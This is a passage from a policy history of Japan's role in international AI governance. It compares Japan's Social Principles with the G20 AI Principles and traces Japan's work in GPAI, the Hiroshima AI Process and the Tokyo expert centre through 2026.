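Japan's own law showed why the second half of the phrase was needed. In February 2019 the drafting council discussed a line in the innovation principle about data flowing across borders. Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN warned that the government risked contradicting itself, because Article 23 of Japan's privacy law barred the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection than Japan's. An official replied that the sentence already made privacy and security a precondition, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, wanted the wording to match the position on data that Japan would take to the G20. The Tsukuba wording avoids the contradiction by calling for everyone to respect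 existing law, but a government with strict limits on data exports could therefore sign without loosening them.

### Japan's principles beside the G20's

Nikkei's early report *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*, apparently an English version of the story that Sudoh had corrected, said that Japan would call on G20 members to adopt its seven rules in Osaka. Nishimura & Asahi (2018), the law firm of council member Shinnosuke Fukuoka, described the more modest aim of presenting the principles at the summit. An overview by the Japanese digital policy foundation JIPDEC (2023) says that Japan did propose the Social Principles to the G20.

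The G20 ministers adopted a text that differed from whatever Japan had proposed. Ichikawa describes it as almost the same as the OECD's. The table pairs each of Japan's principles with the closest part of the annex.

| Social Principles | Nearest G20 clause | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | 1.2, with part of 1.1 | G20 adds democratic values, labour rights and the capacity for human determination |
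| Education and literacy | 2.4, with a little of 1.3 | G20 concentrates on workers and skills; Japan wanted education from early childhood to old age |
| Privacy protection | 1.2 and 1.4 | G20 has no separate principle; privacy is one value in a list and one risk among several |
| Security | 1.4 | G20 adds traceability and asks for risk management in every phase of a system's life, but has no warning about dependence on a few AI systems |
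| Fair competition | 2.3(b) | G20 has only a call to encourage "innovation and competition" |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 | G20 adds a way for people to challenge decisions that harm them |
| Innovation | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.5 | G20 includes public investment; free movement of data is in the main statement instead |

Four of the seven principles have a counterpart in Section 1, which the ministers supported, and these four are also the most common. Ichikawa compared eight sets of principles from around the world and found much the same topics in almost all of them, although each set grouped them differently. An overlap on security or transparency is therefore little evidence of who influenced whom.

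Japan's more distinctive principles are a better test of its influence, and the G20 text reflects them poorly. Officials had hoped to present fair competition and innovation abroad as Japan's own contribution. Innovation appears mainly in Section 2, where fair competition is reduced to one word. The G20 clause covers none of the abuses of dominance that Japan's principle addressed. The communications ministry's table comparing the Social Principles with the OECD's text has no row for either subject.

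The G20 text even differs from the Japanese drafters' position on human intervention. Members of the council had opposed a sentence about designing systems so that people could intervene. A little over three months later, Japan chaired a meeting that supported safeguards such as the capacity for human determination. The phrase is vague, and AI actors need only adopt safeguards that suit the context and the state of the art, but it is closer to the European position than to the council's.

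The case that Japan influenced the process is stronger. Ichikawa credits the communications ministry's lobbying with helping to bring about the OECD principles. Koichi Hori, a council member who co-chaired a session at a G7 conference in Montreal in December 2018, found that Canadians and Europeans knew the ministry's reports well. However, when the European Commission's ethics advisers called for AI principles in March 2018, they cited work by engineers' associations, American companies and the University of Montreal but, as Ichikawa notes, nothing from Japan.

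Japan's clearest success was probably using its presidency to get countries that had not signed the OECD text to accept it. It also got its own vocabulary into the surrounding statement, in which the ministers shared the notion of a human-centered future society "promoted as Society 5.0 in Japan". The communications ministry's newsletter on the *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019) listed the first G20 agreement on AI principles at the top of the results but did not mention that the principles came from the OECD, which made Japan's contribution look larger than it was.

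### After Osaka

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto tracks what leaders promise at each summit. For *The 2019 G20 Osaka Summit Commitments*, Brittaney Warren (2019) identified 143 commitments, six of them on digitalization, including one to a human-centered approach to AI. She put the words welcoming the G20 AI Principles in square brackets, which she also used for other passages that give context but contain no commitment. This seems right, since leaders can welcome a document without promising to follow it. Leaving the principles out of the commitment also makes compliance hard to judge, because anyone scoring a country would first have to decide what a human-centered approach requires.

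JIPDEC reports that G20 leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the G20 AI Principles in New Delhi in September 2023. The OECD revised its Recommendation in 2024, but changes to that text do not automatically alter the G20's annex, which is a separate document.

The emphasis had shifted by September 2026, when G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, under an American presidency. In *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), they acknowledged the G20's earlier work on AI, "notably the G20 AI Principles", and recognised "human-centric and reliable approaches" to adopting AI securely. The 2019 text therefore remains a reference, but acknowledging earlier work is weaker than the commitment that leaders made in Osaka.

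The main result of the meeting was *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the United States proposed and every member endorsed. They are also non-binding, and call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). According to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*, the ministers also wanted any new rules to fill gaps in existing law rather than duplicate it. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, attended and spoke afterwards of using AI for growth and prosperity.

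This shift had precedents in 2019. The ministers had already promised in Tsukuba to look for barriers to innovation that they could remove, and under the seventh of Japan's own principles, the government was to reform regulations that impeded innovation.

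## Japan as a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI

The G20 has no permanent staff, and its AI Principles left open who would work out how to apply them. Japan's government hoped some of this work would happen in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which it helped found on 15 June 2020. GPAI, first proposed by Canada and France, brings governments and outside experts together to study AI and run practical projects.

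### From an expert panel to a partnership

Canada and France issued a joint statement on AI in June 2018, and GPAI's launch followed two years of work by their diplomats, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) explains that GPAI was originally planned as a counterpart to the UN's climate panel, whose scientists assess research for governments.

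Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced the panel at the G7 conference in Montreal in December 2018. An adviser to Canada's innovation minister wanted to hear Japan's views and spoke with the engineering professor Koichi Hori and a Japanese communications ministry official in a separate room for about 30 minutes. Hori described the conversation to the drafting council a week later, at a meeting whose minutes the Cabinet Office published.

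Hori had told the Canadians that he was speaking only as a researcher. Many organisations already had similar panels, and he saw little point in adding another. He also asked what concrete first step the new body could take, and suggested starting by sharing best practices and information about problems when they occurred. These tasks are modest, but a panel that took them on could have produced results fairly quickly.

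He also noticed that many speakers in Montreal brought up China. They called it a very difficult political problem, but none of them proposed a way to deal with it.

France and Canada formally proposed what became the Global Partnership on AI at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019 (OECD, 2020). According to Brookings, every G7 member except the United States supported it, so Japan was an early supporter. Canada and France saw the panel as a check on America's free-market approach to AI. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence how it developed and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. It backed a secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD's principles as the foundation. According to Brookings, the "panel" became a "partnership" because the United States wanted no association with climate change.

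Japan's communications and economy ministries both joined GPAI. The day after the launch, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said in a press release, *Establishment of GPAI and Participation* (2020), that it would keep contributing through GPAI to talks on putting the G20 AI Principles into practice.

The economy ministry was concerned with companies. PwC, a consultancy that followed GPAI's work for the ministry, wrote that discussions in such bodies create standards in practice, and that these were likely to affect Japanese firms. In another report for the ministry, PwC argued that Japan needed to lead international talks on AI policy to avoid losing competitiveness. Ministers made this point more defensively in AI Strategy 2021. They mentioned the European Parliament's proposals on liability for AI and wrote that Japan must work with other countries to prevent excessive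 limits on its social and economic activity. Japan therefore joined GPAI partly to spread its ideas and partly to avoid having to follow rules that others had written.

### How GPAI worked and who belonged

The founders of the Global Partnership on AI were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI".

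Experts from industry, civil society, governments and universities worked in four GPAI groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Another group soon took up the response to Covid-19. A centre of expertise in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and one in Paris, run by the French research institute Inria, supported the other two. A council and a steering committee governed GPAI, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. Japan could send experts and ministers, but the centres that organised the projects were in Canada and France, which had proposed GPAI.

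GPAI's founders appealed to "shared democratic values" and, unlike the G20, included neither China nor Russia. The smaller membership presumably made agreement easier, but it lacked the breadth that Japan had achieved at the G20 meeting in Tsukuba.

Neither country is likely to join soon. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must currently adhere to the OECD Recommendation and win the consent of every existing member, so the United States could block China on its own. The members have not strictly required democracy, though, since they now include Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy.

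### Japan's experts and its year as chair

Japan's first contribution to GPAI was to send experts. In Japan, METI, the economy ministry, ran a panel with the communications ministry where the Japanese members of different groups could share information.

At GPAI's first plenary, in December 2020, the group on responsible AI presented a catalogue of existing initiatives. The group listed Japan's 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers among 30 promising examples, according to *Report 2021* (2021) by the Conference toward AI Network Society, which had also drafted the guidelines. The listing is a modest honour, but it shows that foreign experts had looked at the Japanese work.

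Japan became GPAI's chair for a year in November 2022 and hosted its annual summit in Tokyo on the 21st and 22nd, the first in Asia. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022), officials said they would use GPAI's work to promote the democratic value of human-centric AI and so foster people's trust. The 24 member countries and the EU took part in the ministerial meeting and adopted GPAI's first ministers' declaration, as the ministry reported in *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022). The summit also included 21 side events. Osamu Sudoh, who had chaired the drafting council, led one on the role that companies, researchers and the public should play in governing AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *GPAIサミット2022結果概要*.

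The declaration, published by GPAI (2022), contains few firm commitments. The ministers reaffirmed the OECD's principles, opposed unlawful and irresponsible uses of AI, and supported Japan's intention to promote a resilient society. The most practical passage dealt with funding, since GPAI still had no settled way to pay for its work more than two years after its launch. The ministers welcomed new terms of reference that would allow for a method of financing projects, and encouraged members to contribute money to the secretariat and a proposed pooled fund.

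### The Hiroshima AI Process and the Tokyo centre

Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023. At their Hiroshima summit in May, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. In June, Japan surveyed the G7 members. Although it was chairing GPAI at the time, it asked the OECD to analyse the answers, and the OECD finished its report within about three months. Every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI, according to JIPDEC, and most named threats to intellectual property and privacy. GPAI attended the ministers' online meeting that September.

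In October the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. On 1 December, at a meeting chaired by Japan's communications minister Junji Suzuki, G7 ministers agreed on guidelines for both developers and users, according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023). The Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a wider group of supporters, included 53 countries by September 2024, among them Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, according to Brookings.

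The OECD also took on the follow-up, opening a reporting framework in February 2025 through which developers publish accounts of how they apply the code. The developers write these accounts themselves, so they are not independent evidence, but outsiders can compare them.

The Hiroshima process also gave Japan a reason to ask for its own GPAI centre. At a ministers' meeting in India in December 2023, the government proposed a third centre, in Tokyo, to support research in line with the new principles and code and to provide evidence for policy on generative AI. The members agreed, and the centre opened on 1 July 2024 inside NICT, the national communications research institute.

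Its first international conference was a two-day workshop in May 2025, which more than 170 people from 41 countries attended, 44 per cent of them from government agencies. Hiroaki Kitano, the drafting council's former vice-chair, gave the keynote speech. In the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025), the organisers list the projects that participants proposed:

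- "living labs" where people could share data and examples of useful AI, with an eye to developing countries;
- an item-by-item map of the main governance frameworks, including the OECD's principles, the EU's codes of practice and the Hiroshima process, to show where they differ or conflict;
- voluntary technical standards and contract terms for sharing data across borders;
- a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and to test whether AI is culturally safe;
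- a review of the tools for governing open-source AI, to find out what is missing.

The map could be especially useful because comparing individual measures can reveal differences that shared headings hide. The organisers reported the ideas to GPAI's plenary in June 2025, when all of them were still proposals.

### GPAI's record and its merger with the OECD

Brookings blames GPAI's early troubles on its structure, its budget and confusion about its purpose. Because the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, the other members felt little ownership of it. Governments can fund an international organisation fairly easily, but find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. To attract members, GPAI had also told them that their contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover.

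In Brookings' view, the disagreement about GPAI's purpose did the most damage. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy, but several governments, including the US government, insisted that policy was their own job and that GPAI should supply practical tools. This led to frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts defined AI, developed a way to classify AI systems, and began work on tracking incidents. Hori had suggested in 2018 that the new panel start with information about problems, and the OECD ended up doing that work. His worry about adding another panel to a crowded field also looks justified.

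PwC's report on GPAI's work in 2021 lists guidelines for recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, and seven recommendations to governments on using AI in pandemics. In July 2023, according to JIPDEC, GPAI published a more specific proposal that developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI systems, should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting what a model generates before releasing it. Consumers could then check whether a text or image came from that model. A legislature could turn this proposal into a rule, so the complaint about the usefulness of GPAI's outputs doesn't apply equally to all its work.

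GPAI's membership is another argument in its favour, but it is weak evidence of how much governments valued the work, because joining required little of them. Brookings itself calls the growth from 15 founders to 29 members an impressive diplomatic achievement, and the think tank CIRSD wrote that GPAI perhaps had the strongest state-level support of any international AI organisation.

In June 2024, GPAI's executive council approved a plan to combine with the OECD's work on AI, according to a GPAI concept note (2024). Ministers agreed on the new arrangement in New Delhi on 3 July, where Japan's vice-minister Hiroshi Yoshida spoke for the outgoing chair (Press Information Bureau, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024*, 2024). The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) lists lower costs, less duplication, and an equal footing for all OECD and GPAI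 countries as the reasons for the change. The partnership kept GPAI's name and began with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024).

By 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries and the EU, and more than 500 experts. Its plenary meets twice a year and approves the work programme, and its council met in New Delhi in February 2026. New members pay €20,000 a year, which is very little compared with the five to seven million dollars a year that Brookings thinks a new international body needs, but GPAI can now also draw on the OECD's budget. The change seems to have suited Japan, which was already an OECD member and whose centre is now represented on the council alongside those in Montreal and Paris.

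### The target of a multilateral framework

AI Strategy 2019 tasked the government with building a multilateral framework on AI principles by fiscal 2021, which ended in March 2022. The strategy does not mention GPAI, which was founded a year later.

The Cabinet Office treated GPAI and the multilateral framework as separate in its June 2020 follow-up, and the ministers did the same a year later in AI Strategy 2021. They described GPAI in the ethics chapter and told the communications and economy ministries to show initiative in it. Just above that, under the same goal, they listed the framework as continuing.

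There was a case for counting GPAI as the framework in the strategy's target. In 2021 the ministers used the term "AI social principles" for the EU's guidelines as well as Japan's, so the framework did not have to rest on the seven Japanese principles. GPAI was multilateral, it was based on an OECD text that Japanese experts had helped to prepare, and it began almost two years before the deadline. But the target also included work towards preventing ethics dumping, which the founders did not mention in their joint statement. The Hiroshima principles and code are closer to a framework that Japan itself led, but the G7 leaders endorsed them about a year and a half after the deadline, and they apply only to advanced AI.
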